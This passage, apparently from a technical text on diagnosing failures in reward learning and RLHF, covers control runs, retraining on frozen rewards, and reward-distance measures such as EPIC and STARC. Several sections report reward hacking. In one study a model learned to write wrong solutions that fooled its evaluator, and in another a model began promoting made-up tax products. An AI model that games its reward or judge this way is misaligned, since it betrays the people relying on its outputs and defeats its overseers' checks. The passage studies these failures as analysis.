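The returns are also averages over random samples. If the return from a single run has a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of 5 × √(2/20) = 1.6, so a measured gap of 1 could easily be chance. With 200 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.5. Using the same prompts or starting positions for both policies removes some of the variation in the difference.

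Collecting new answers matters more than grading old ones again. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 questions that required searching. The final answers differed between the runs for 29.3% of the questions. Grading one set of answers twice changed the score only from 67.67% to 66.33%.

People's votes can also make a correct learned reward look wrong, because a vote records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose the comparison policy is 1 point better on 90 prompts and 20 points worse on the other 10. It wins 90% of the votes, but its average true reward is 1.1 points lower, so a learned reward that gives it a lower average ranks it correctly.

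### Control runs on a known reward

A comparison policy can show that the optimiser failed to find a better policy, but not why it failed. In a *control run*, researchers use the same algorithm, settings and environment to train a policy on a reward they know is correct. If this policy also fails, the optimiser can't learn the task, however good the learned reward is.

The Atari game Private Eye shows why such a control is useful. Ibarz and colleagues report that earlier researchers found reinforcement learning hardly improved on imitating an expert in this game, even when the reward was the game's own score. If a policy trained on a learned reward fails to beat imitation there, that is therefore only weak evidence against the learned reward.

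In their own runs, however, training on preferences made the policy much worse than imitation, unless the program also generated labels that ranked the expert's clips above the policy's early ones. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the reward probably caused the difference.

A successful control run shows only that the optimiser works with the known reward; the learned reward may be flatter or noisier, and so harder to optimise. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because they found deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to the scale. A control run on unscaled game points would therefore test the optimiser under different conditions. Researchers can make the control stricter by compressing the known reward until it varies as little as the learned one.

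Engineers usually don't know the true reward for the task they want a language model to do, so they have to test the optimiser on a substitute, such as a program that rates sentiment. Failure on an easy substitute would be a strong sign that something is wrong with the training program, but success doesn't show that the optimiser can handle a harder task.

Training on random rewards is a control against crediting the reward with an improvement it didn't cause. Shao and colleagues included such a run because they used Qwen models, which can improve for spurious reasons. The real rewards led to better results than the random ones, so at least part of the gain came from the content of the reward.

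### Changing the optimiser

Engineers can compare a policy with one that a second optimiser produces for the same learned reward. If the second policy earns a higher return, the first optimiser has fallen short. If several optimisers reach high returns under the learned reward and people dislike every result, the reward is the more likely cause. Engineers can also vary the strength of one optimiser and check whether quality rises and then falls with increasing strength, as Gao and colleagues found.

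A learned reward that passes a test with a weak optimiser can still fail with a strong one. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to comparisons on which people disagreed. They trained one ordinary Bradley–Terry model on *soft labels*, the share of people who preferred each answer, and another on only the majority's choice. A third model predicted an average score and a variance for each answer. Their own *two-anchor* versions also learned from labels showing whether an answer exceeded a low and a high standard of quality.

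They used each reward model for best-of-n sampling and for PPO training of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A separate reward model with 13 billion parameters served as the gold judge on 500 held-out prompts. The accuracy column gives results on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Gold score with best-of-n | Gold score during PPO |
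|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | Similar to the next two | No quick decline |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | Similar | Quick decline |
| Average and variance | 73.2% | Similar | Quick decline |
| Two-anchor versions | 78.4–82.1% | Higher | Stable |

Neither best-of-n sampling nor accuracy predicted the difference between the first three models. The two that failed under PPO had higher accuracy than the one that didn't.

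One reason may be that PPO, unlike best-of-n sampling, can reach answers that the starting model would almost never give. The scale of the scores may matter too. Tripling every score makes no difference to best-of-n sampling, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as dividing β by three. Fang and colleagues found that majority labels produced larger gaps between scores than soft labels did. With the same β, PPO would therefore move the policy further from the starting model with majority labels, even if the two reward models ranked every answer in the same order.

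Fang and colleagues attribute the quick declines to reward hacking, their term for exploiting errors in the learned reward. This explanation holds only if the learned score kept rising while the gold score fell, because unstable PPO training would also lower the gold score. No people judged the answers, and all the reward models compared learned from one dataset, so the result shows that such a divergence can happen but not how common it is.

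### Relearning

In relearning, a researcher freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it, and scores that policy on the true reward. This tests the learned reward on a policy that had no part in producing it. Ibarz and colleagues did this with Atari games in 2018. McKinney and colleagues write that relearning failures appeared there too, but that the experiment took up only half a page and didn't examine what makes such failures more or less likely.

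McKinney and colleagues studied this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used Christiano and colleagues' loop with a simulated labeller and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. They varied only how much the original policy trained during the loop, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 retrained policies.

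More training produced better original policies but worse retrained ones. Someone who judged the rewards only by the original policies would have chosen the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips explain this. After 8 million steps, most of the clips showed the robot running well, while the clips from the 1-million-step runs covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward fitted mostly to good running may give a new policy little useful feedback on the poor movements it starts with. This is a hypothesis that they didn't test, for example by adding clips of poor running to the 8-million-step runs.

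It is also unclear whether the rewards or the retraining failed on HalfCheetah, because McKinney and colleagues scored the retrained policies only on the true reward. The two-policy test could show which. If the original policy scored higher than the retrained one on the frozen reward, retraining would have missed a better solution. Otherwise the reward would misrank the two. The same algorithm did better on rewards from the shorter runs, so the task wasn't too hard for it, but a reward that scores poor movements almost equally could still have kept the algorithm from improving.

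A second experiment removed this ambiguity. An agent moved on a 20-by-20 grid and earned reward for staying inside. A wall with a narrow gap divided the grid into an inside half and an outside half. The grid was small enough for a computer to calculate the new policy exactly instead of training it, so the optimiser couldn't be at fault.

With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so their performance did not reveal that the single networks were unreliable.

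The original agent spent most of its time inside, so few comparisons involved the outside half. Neural networks can give squares there a high score by accident, an error McKinney and colleagues call a *reward delusion*. Suppose the best inside squares score 10, and a network's scores for 200 unvisited squares vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The chance that at least one of them scores above 10 is 71%. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 1.8 and the chance to about two in a million. The errors of real networks are correlated, so averaging will help less.

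Training the original policy for longer didn't always make the reward less useful. In a simpler grid, where the agent only had to reach one corner, new policies did about as well as the originals however long the originals had trained. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the original agent there either finds the best route in every round or never explores enough to learn anything, so a gradual decline can't occur. They also caution that HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs, and that their remedies may not work for larger systems.

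If new policies trained on the reward do well, the reward can train good policies with that algorithm and from those starting points. A stronger optimiser may still exploit errors in the reward. A single retrained policy can make the reward look better or worse than it is, as the single-network results on the grid show, so the test needs several seeds. For large language models, this takes a lot of compute.

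### Learned reward and independent quality side by side

During a single training run, engineers can track an independent measure of quality alongside the learned reward. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the two usual curves, for the learned reward and the KL divergence, show no sign of overoptimisation because the policy is doing exactly what it is trained to do. It says production teams often skip the independent evaluation or run it only on the final version.

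In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model wrote solutions to reasoning problems and was rewarded based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the learned reward kept rising, so the optimiser wasn't the cause of the drop. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoided it but left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

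DR Tulu is a harder case. Shao and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports during training. The researchers ran the same reinforcement learning twice, starting once from the open model Qwen3-8B and once from a version of it that had already learned to imitate research sessions by GPT-5.

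The run that started directly from Qwen3-8B reached the higher training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks, and it called the search tools much more often. If the benchmarks measure what people want, then by the two-policy test the training reward misranks these policies. But the benchmarks also use rubrics and AI judges, so the result shows only that the two evaluations disagree, and the training reward isn't necessarily wrong.

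Shao and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which they didn't test. Their training rubrics may not cover the features that the benchmark rubrics reward. The policy may have learned to write in ways that GPT-4.1-mini scores highly but the benchmarks' judges don't. A weaker starting model may also produce so few good reports that the judge has to choose between poor ones by superficial features. Among runs from the same starting model, higher training reward usually did go with better benchmark results.

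The policy might also do well on the training questions but badly on new ones. To check this, the training judge could score both policies on the benchmark questions. If the Qwen3-8B run still scored higher, the judges or rubrics would be the problem. If it scored lower, the policy would have failed to generalise.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three strong models from different developers to distinguish judge errors from rubric errors. If the training judge says that an answer meets a criterion and the panel disagrees, the error is in the training judge. If strong judges favour an answer when they use the rubric but rate it lower overall without one, the rubric omits something important. The same comparison could distinguish between the first two explanations for DR Tulu.

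A drop in the learned reward can have a trivial cause. During the main DR Tulu run, the researchers' account with a search service ran out of credit, so searches returned errors and the reward fell. The policy kept improving anyway. It did much better on the benchmarks at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, which was just before the problem began.

### A taxonomy based on the direction of change

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, turns this comparison of curves into an automatic classification. It takes the answers to a prompt at two points in training and records whether the learned reward and the score from an AI judge rose or fell:

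| Learned reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |

In the other 1,472 of the 1,920 cases, at least one score stayed the same. Abahana calls it "evaluator gaming" when a second judge's score moves in the opposite direction to the first judge's.

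The data don't fully support the labels. If both scores moved at random, each of the four classes would have about 112 cases, which is close to what Abahana found. The classification counts any change larger than 0.00000001, so even a trivial fluctuation can be labelled reward hacking or a collapse. Comparing averages over all prompts gives 4 cases of reward hacking among 31 changes, but none if both scores have to change by more than 0.1.

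Abahana also trained a model to predict reward hacking before it happens, with some success. Reward hacking here means that the judge's score falls while the learned reward rises. The strongest predictor was a high earlier score from the judge, and a low earlier learned reward also made the label more likely. Random variation would produce the same pattern, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average.

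*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting a rate of reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as hacking, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Abahana reported the unit and the rule but didn't repeat the training runs with different seeds. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, the study used only 64 prompts, and no people checked the judges. Abahana acknowledges most of these limits.

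Keeping the scores for each prompt is still useful, because an average can hide a serious failure. In one of Abahana's examples, a model asked about tax software began to recommend "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose slightly, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. A person can tell that the reward is wrong about this pair by reading the two answers, but not just from the reward rising while the judges' scores fell.

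### An order for the tests

Someone facing a bad policy should begin with the tests that only score existing policies, since these need far less computation than new training runs:

1. **Check that the policy is really worse.** Collect new answers from the trained policy and a comparison policy on the same prompts, and have people judge them without knowing which is which. Rule out faults in the prompt or the tools.
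2. **Score both policies with the frozen learned reward.** Record the returns with and without the KL penalty, and use enough samples for the gap to exceed the noise.
3. **If the comparison policy scores higher even with the penalty, work on the optimiser.** Look for groups of equal rewards in the training records, then do a control run on a known reward of the same scale. If the control run fails, change the algorithm or its settings, or help it explore. If it succeeds, the learned reward may be too flat or noisy to optimise. Return to step 2 after any repair, because the reward may still be wrong.
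4. **If the comparison policy scores higher only without the penalty, β is probably too large.** Lower it gradually and have people check the answers at each stage.
5. **If the trained policy scores higher without the penalty but people prefer the other, work on the reward.** Further training on it is risky. Find the prompts with the largest disagreement, collect comparisons of those answers and fit the reward again.
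6. **If the reward and the people both favour the trained policy, find a better comparison.** Human-written answers can still reveal a misranking when the tester leaves out the penalty.
7. **If the problem appears only in new situations, repeat the comparison there.** As with CoinRun, a low learned score for the bad behaviour points to goal misgeneralisation, which calls for more varied training, and a high score points to the reward.
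8. **After a repair, increase the optimisation in stages.** Measure quality independently at each one. If other policies will also train on the reward, freeze it and retrain several from scratch first.

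## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

All the tests so far need at least one trained policy. In an artificial experiment, where researchers know the true reward, they can also compare it with the learned reward directly. This comparison doesn't use an optimiser, so the optimiser can't have caused a bad result. But it is hard to decide what counts as a difference, because two reward functions can assign very different values and still lead to the same behaviour.

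### Differences that don't change the best policy

Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor way to compare them. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values but leaves the ranking of policies the same, because every return grows by the same factor. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with almost equal values, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

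Potential shaping can disguise a reward more thoroughly. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there are two states, γ is 0.9, and arriving in state 2 earns a reward of 1. State 1 has a potential of 0 and state 2 has a potential of 10:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
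|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |

A run that moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there forever has a return of 10 under both rewards, although the shaped reward appears to give credit for moving to state 2 and not for staying there. A run that stays in state 1 has a return of 0 under both. Every run that starts in state 2 has a return 10 lower under the shaped reward.

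This happens because the potentials cancel along a run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In an endless run only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can change where a run starts. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards *equivalent* if you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

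Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. It is harmless only if runs never end, as we saw with the corridor robot that learned to avoid its charger. A comparison that ignores added constants will miss this fault unless it includes the empty steps after a run ends.

### What the data leave undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study *partially identifiable* rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data.

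Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. An expert who always picks A from the outcomes A, B and C shows only that A is best, which fits values of 10, 8 and 0 as well as values of 10, 0 and 8. One comparison between B and C would rule out one of these two sets of values. Comparisons from a labeller who never makes a mistake reveal only the order of the options, but comparisons from a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model also reveal the differences in value between them.

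Whether comparisons can detect potential shaping depends on the clips. Over endless runs that start in the same state, the two rewards in the table give exactly the same differences in return, so no number of comparisons can separate them. One-step clips can. Under the original reward, a Bradley–Terry labeller would choose equally often between "1 to 2" and "2 to 2", since both earn 1. Under the shaped reward the gap is 10, and the labeller would almost always choose the first. (This assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, which Knox and colleagues dispute.)

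The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policies wherever someone will use the reward. Potential shaping is harmless everywhere, but the uncertainty about B and C is harmless only while A is available.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inferred reward has to match a person's real intentions if it is used to understand that person, but not if it is used only to imitate them. They also cite a 2021 finding by Cao and colleagues that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the example, watching the expert once while A is closed would show that the expert prefers B to C.

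### EPIC distance

*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0. The calculation has two stages. The first puts each reward into a *canonical form*, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ · E[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. The formula takes the reward of a step and adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends. It then subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where the step begins, and a constant.

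In the two-state example there is one action, and both states are equally likely. Under the shaped reward, the average for leaving state 1 is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, the average for leaving state 2 is −5, and the overall average is 0. The step from 1 to 2 becomes

10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5

Under the original reward all three averages are 0.5, so the same step becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. After the same calculation for all four steps, the shaped rewards 0, 10, −10, 0 and the original rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 both become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. The shaping disappears because a higher potential in state 2 raises the reward for arriving there and lowers the average reward for leaving it by the same discounted amount.

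The second stage removes differences of scale. It draws steps from a *coverage distribution*, calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over those steps, and converts it into the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and a reward and its negative are 1 apart, which is the maximum distance.

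EPIC distance separates the two cases that looked identical in the earlier three-outcome example. The true values were 10, 8 and 0, the sound reward was 9, 8 and 3, and the unsound reward was 5, 6 and 9. For a single choice, the canonical form is the reward minus its average, up to a constant. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the distance from the true reward is 0.02 for the sound reward and almost exactly 1 for the unsound one.

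A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole runs under the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues tried this on a point that moves along a line towards the origin from a random starting position. The simpler method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, whereas EPIC gave less than 0.001. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so it distorts the correlation when the starting state varies.

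Correlating returns, the simpler method, detected one similarity that EPIC did not. For a one-legged robot, it gave a smaller distance between rewards for running and for backflips when both favoured the same direction, whereas EPIC put them about 0.71 apart regardless of direction.

EPIC is also faster than training policies on the rewards. On the line task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training with three random seeds per reward would have taken more than four hours.

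### From distance to regret

A small distance is useful only if it limits the harm from optimising the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that it does. If π\* is the best policy for the true reward R, π̂\* is the best policy for the learned reward, and D is the EPIC distance between the rewards, then

J(π\*) − J(π̂\*) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors add up over long runs. K describes coverage. At any given time, the probability that either policy takes a particular step is at most K times that step's probability in the coverage distribution. K plays the same role as the ratio C in the earlier bound on a policy's error. If the best policy for the learned reward takes a step that has zero probability in the coverage distribution, no finite K exists and the guarantee doesn't hold.

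A small example shows how loose the limit is. Suppose the two-state task has one action that leads to state 1 and another that leads to state 2. A uniform distribution over the eight combinations of start, action and destination gives each a probability of 1/8. The best policy eventually repeats the step from state 2 to state 2 with probability 1, so K = 8. With ‖R‖₂ = 0.71 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 905 × D. The highest possible return is 10, so when D is above 0.011, the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000 under uniform coverage.

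Leaving out the four impossible combinations would halve K in the two-state task. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad distribution that includes only plausible steps. They allow steps that are impossible in the training environment but may become possible later, because the theorem also covers environments where nobody has tested the reward.

A large distance doesn't prove that a reward will cause harm. The reward of 10, 0 and 8 for outcomes whose true values are 10, 8 and 0 has a distance of 0.76, which is larger than that of an uncorrelated reward, but it causes no regret as long as A, the first outcome, is available. Gleave and colleagues add that no distance could guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the policy does, every policy has the same return, so even the worst reward causes no regret.

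### The PointMaze experiment

Since the bound is so loose, the case for EPIC rests mainly on experiments. The most informative one uses PointMaze, where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data. They learned one by *regression*, fitting the true reward's values directly, and another from preference comparisons. They learned the other two from demonstrations using AIRL. One of these depended only on the state, and the other also depended on the action.

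They measured each reward's distance from the true one on steps taken by a policy that acts at random, by an expert, and by a mixture that switched between the two during a run. They then trained nine new policies from scratch on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
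|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL had trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, which hid the problem. The distances revealed it before anyone retrained a policy, and they ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions.

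The distances also predicted failure in the maze with the moved wall, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall. Regret and distance fell together while the rewards were being fitted.

But distance didn't rank the good rewards correctly. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference reward did better than policies trained on the regression reward or even the true reward, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The true reward is correct by definition, so it must have been harder to optimise. The experiment supports using EPIC to tell good rewards from very bad ones, but gives little reason to choose a reward at distance 0.03 over one at 0.07. It also covers only a few rewards in one simple task.

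### A reward built to pass the test

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward in the last row to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. That state is far from the start and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to go.

On random or expert steps, Mirage looked better than the preference reward. Its distance on expert steps was 0.00005, which is practically perfect, but policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The flaw showed up on the mixture of expert and random actions, where the distance was 0.397, because the expert actions often took the point round the wall and the random actions then made it stray from the goal.

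The estimate on random steps had a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.035, a far wider relative range than for any of the learned rewards, presumably because it depended on a handful of visits to the mirage. When an average depends on a few extreme values, it needs more samples from the places where those values occur.

A narrow distribution can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined random movement to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as an unrelated reward's. The preference reward's distance rose to 0.463, while Mirage's was almost zero. Gleave and colleagues say that training a policy and watching it has the same weakness, since any test based only on a reward's outputs can evaluate the reward only on the steps included in the test.

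### Using the environment's rules

EPIC's canonical form combines states at random, so computing it may involve using the learned reward to score a robot that jumps across the room in one step. A neural network will return a number for this jump, but the number may be meaningless because the network's training data never included such a jump.

But if the program leaves the strange steps out of the averages, the shaping may no longer cancel. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) derives how much of the shaping can remain when the sample lacks some steps. In the one-action example, suppose the step from 2 to 1 is missing and the program averages over the steps it has. The measured distance between the original and shaped rewards is then 0.30, although they are equivalent.

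*Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced, uses knowledge of how the environment works to stay closer to realistic steps. For the step from s to s′, it averages the rewards of steps that could really follow from s and from s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is a state the system could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The potentials still cancel, and the second stage is again the Pearson distance.

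The paper reports that DARD reliably predicts how well policies will do, provided the environment doesn't change much between the test and the policy's later use. EPIC doesn't need that condition, but it relies on the reward's scores for impossible steps. DARD doesn't entirely avoid using such scores, because the last term in its formula scores a step from S′ to S″, which may not be neighbouring states.

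Skalse and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with three states that follow a fixed cycle under every policy. Two rewards are 0 on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy earns the same return under both, but their DARD distance is above 0. Skalse and colleagues also note that DARD has no regret bound. A small DARD distance therefore isn't proven to guarantee low regret, though this doesn't show that DARD performs badly.

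### The missing guarantee and STARC

Their more serious objection is to EPIC, whose bound on the loss is proportional to the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂. This size can be enormous even when all policies have nearly the same return, so the loss should instead be compared with the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They prove that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to this gap in any environment.

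A version of the two-state task shows the problem. Action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, arrive in state 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 2, arrive in state 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 1, arrive in state 2 (impossible) | 100 | 100 |
| Action 2, arrive in state 1 (impossible) | −100 | −100 |

With uniform distributions, these rewards are already in canonical form. Their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is only 0.01, yet a policy optimised for the learned reward takes the wrong action and gets the worst possible return, −10 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9. EPIC's bound still holds, but it only limits the loss to about 905, and the actual loss is 20.

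Someone who knows which steps are impossible could leave them out of the coverage distribution, and the distance would then rise to 1. Skalse and colleagues reply that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold when the canonical form and the correlation use different distributions.

Their own proposal is a family of distances called *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. The calculation has three steps:

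1. Put both rewards into a canonical form that depends on the environment.
2. Divide each by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The simplest canonical form uses any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. If V(s) is the return that π would collect from state s, the form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ is the state to which action a actually leads. This is the advantage of the action over what π would do on average. In the table, the rewards for impossible steps drop out, the canonical rewards have opposite signs, and STARC gives the largest possible distance.

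The form is also unchanged by *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to X or Y equally often, a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 1 for each. Skalse and Abate had proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. The STARC distance is 0 in exactly these cases.

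In any given environment, every STARC distance d has two guarantees about pairs of policies where the learned reward scores the second at least as high as the first. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the true return by at most U × d × r, where U is a constant and r is the highest true return minus the lowest. This holds for half-trained policies as well as perfect ones. For some such pair, the loss is also at least L × d × r, where L is a positive constant. The worst-case loss, relative to r, is therefore small if and only if d is small. Any other distance with both guarantees differs from d only by bounded factors.

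This works because a policy can be treated as a point in space and a reward as a direction in that space. The point's coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends on each step, and the return is higher the further the point lies in the reward's direction. The difference that matters between two rewards is the angle between them, measured only along directions in which policies can differ.

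These guarantees hold only for the environment in which the distance was calculated. A list of optimal advantages, with one number for each state and action, has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward. But in the corridor, the old advantages failed when a new door to the charger was added on the left of A, because they still gave −1 for moving left. Potential shaping also depends on where a step ends, so it would have given 10 + 0 − 9 = 1 for reaching the charger through that door. Anyone who expects the environment to change has to recalculate the STARC distance for the new one.

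### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated tasks with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair they calculated the regret from using the best policy for the wrong reward, then measured how well it correlated with each distance:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
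| STARC, same measure of size and distance as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC, using sums of absolute values instead | 0.873 |

The researchers tried 223 combinations of canonical form, measure of size and measure of distance. With the other two choices held fixed, STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. Those two choices also mattered. One combination of them cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical form from 0.778 to 0.052.

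STARC's advantage is real, but the test favours STARC because it measures regret in an environment whose rules the researchers know, while EPIC was designed for cases where they don't. The test also uses random tasks and random rewards, which may not resemble the errors that occur in reward learning.

STARC has difficulties of its own in larger tasks, where a program has to estimate it from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for Reacher, the two-jointed robot arm. On the scale they used, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, uncorrelated ones 1.41 and opposite ones 2:

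| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| Reward for two targets, mainly the right one | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the first reward is equivalent to the true one and should have scored 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. That can't be the whole explanation, since the reversed reward scored below its correct value of 2. Noise seems to move every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. An engineer could still use these numbers to rank rewards, but not to decide whether a reward is close enough to the true one to be safe.

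### When the ranking reverses

Tien and colleagues found a failure that affects even the ranking. They measured the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards twice, on the behaviour used to fit the rewards and on the behaviour that appeared while a policy was training on them:

| Learned reward | Distance on the fitting data | Distance during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
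| Labels with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller reward model | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger reward model | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Faulty labels and a larger model both looked like improvements on the fitting data, but both looked worse on the behaviour that mattered, where the larger model's distance rose to what an unrelated reward would get. Only the comparison of hidden and visible inputs gave the same ranking in both cases, and its gap on the fitting data was very large.

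The fitting data combined expert and random actions, much like the mixture that exposed Mirage, so such a mixture does not guarantee good coverage. Optimisation may find behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly and that neither experts nor random policies produce.

These distances are meant to make policy training unnecessary, but the most relevant steps for comparing the rewards are those taken by a policy trained on the learned reward, which partly defeats the purpose. A practical compromise is to train one policy briefly and add its behaviour to the coverage distribution. If the ranking of two rewards then changes, the original distances were not a reliable basis for choosing between them.

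*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that revise a reward over several rounds, using robot-arm tasks and other simulated robots. A reward's distance from a reference reward hardly predicted how well it did on the benchmark. The correlations were −0.08 and +0.08 for the two groups of tasks, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. Over five rounds on the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

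The distances came from 1,024 steps by policies that were already competent, so they reflected little of the mistakes a new policy makes. The reference is also only one of the rewards that work. Another reward can lead to success on the same task while ranking some behaviour differently, as the reward of 10, 0 and 8 did.

### When nobody knows the true reward

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances mainly for datasets that include the true reward. Real human preference data doesn't include the true reward, so a learned reward's distance from it can't be measured, but comparing learned rewards with one another can still be informative.

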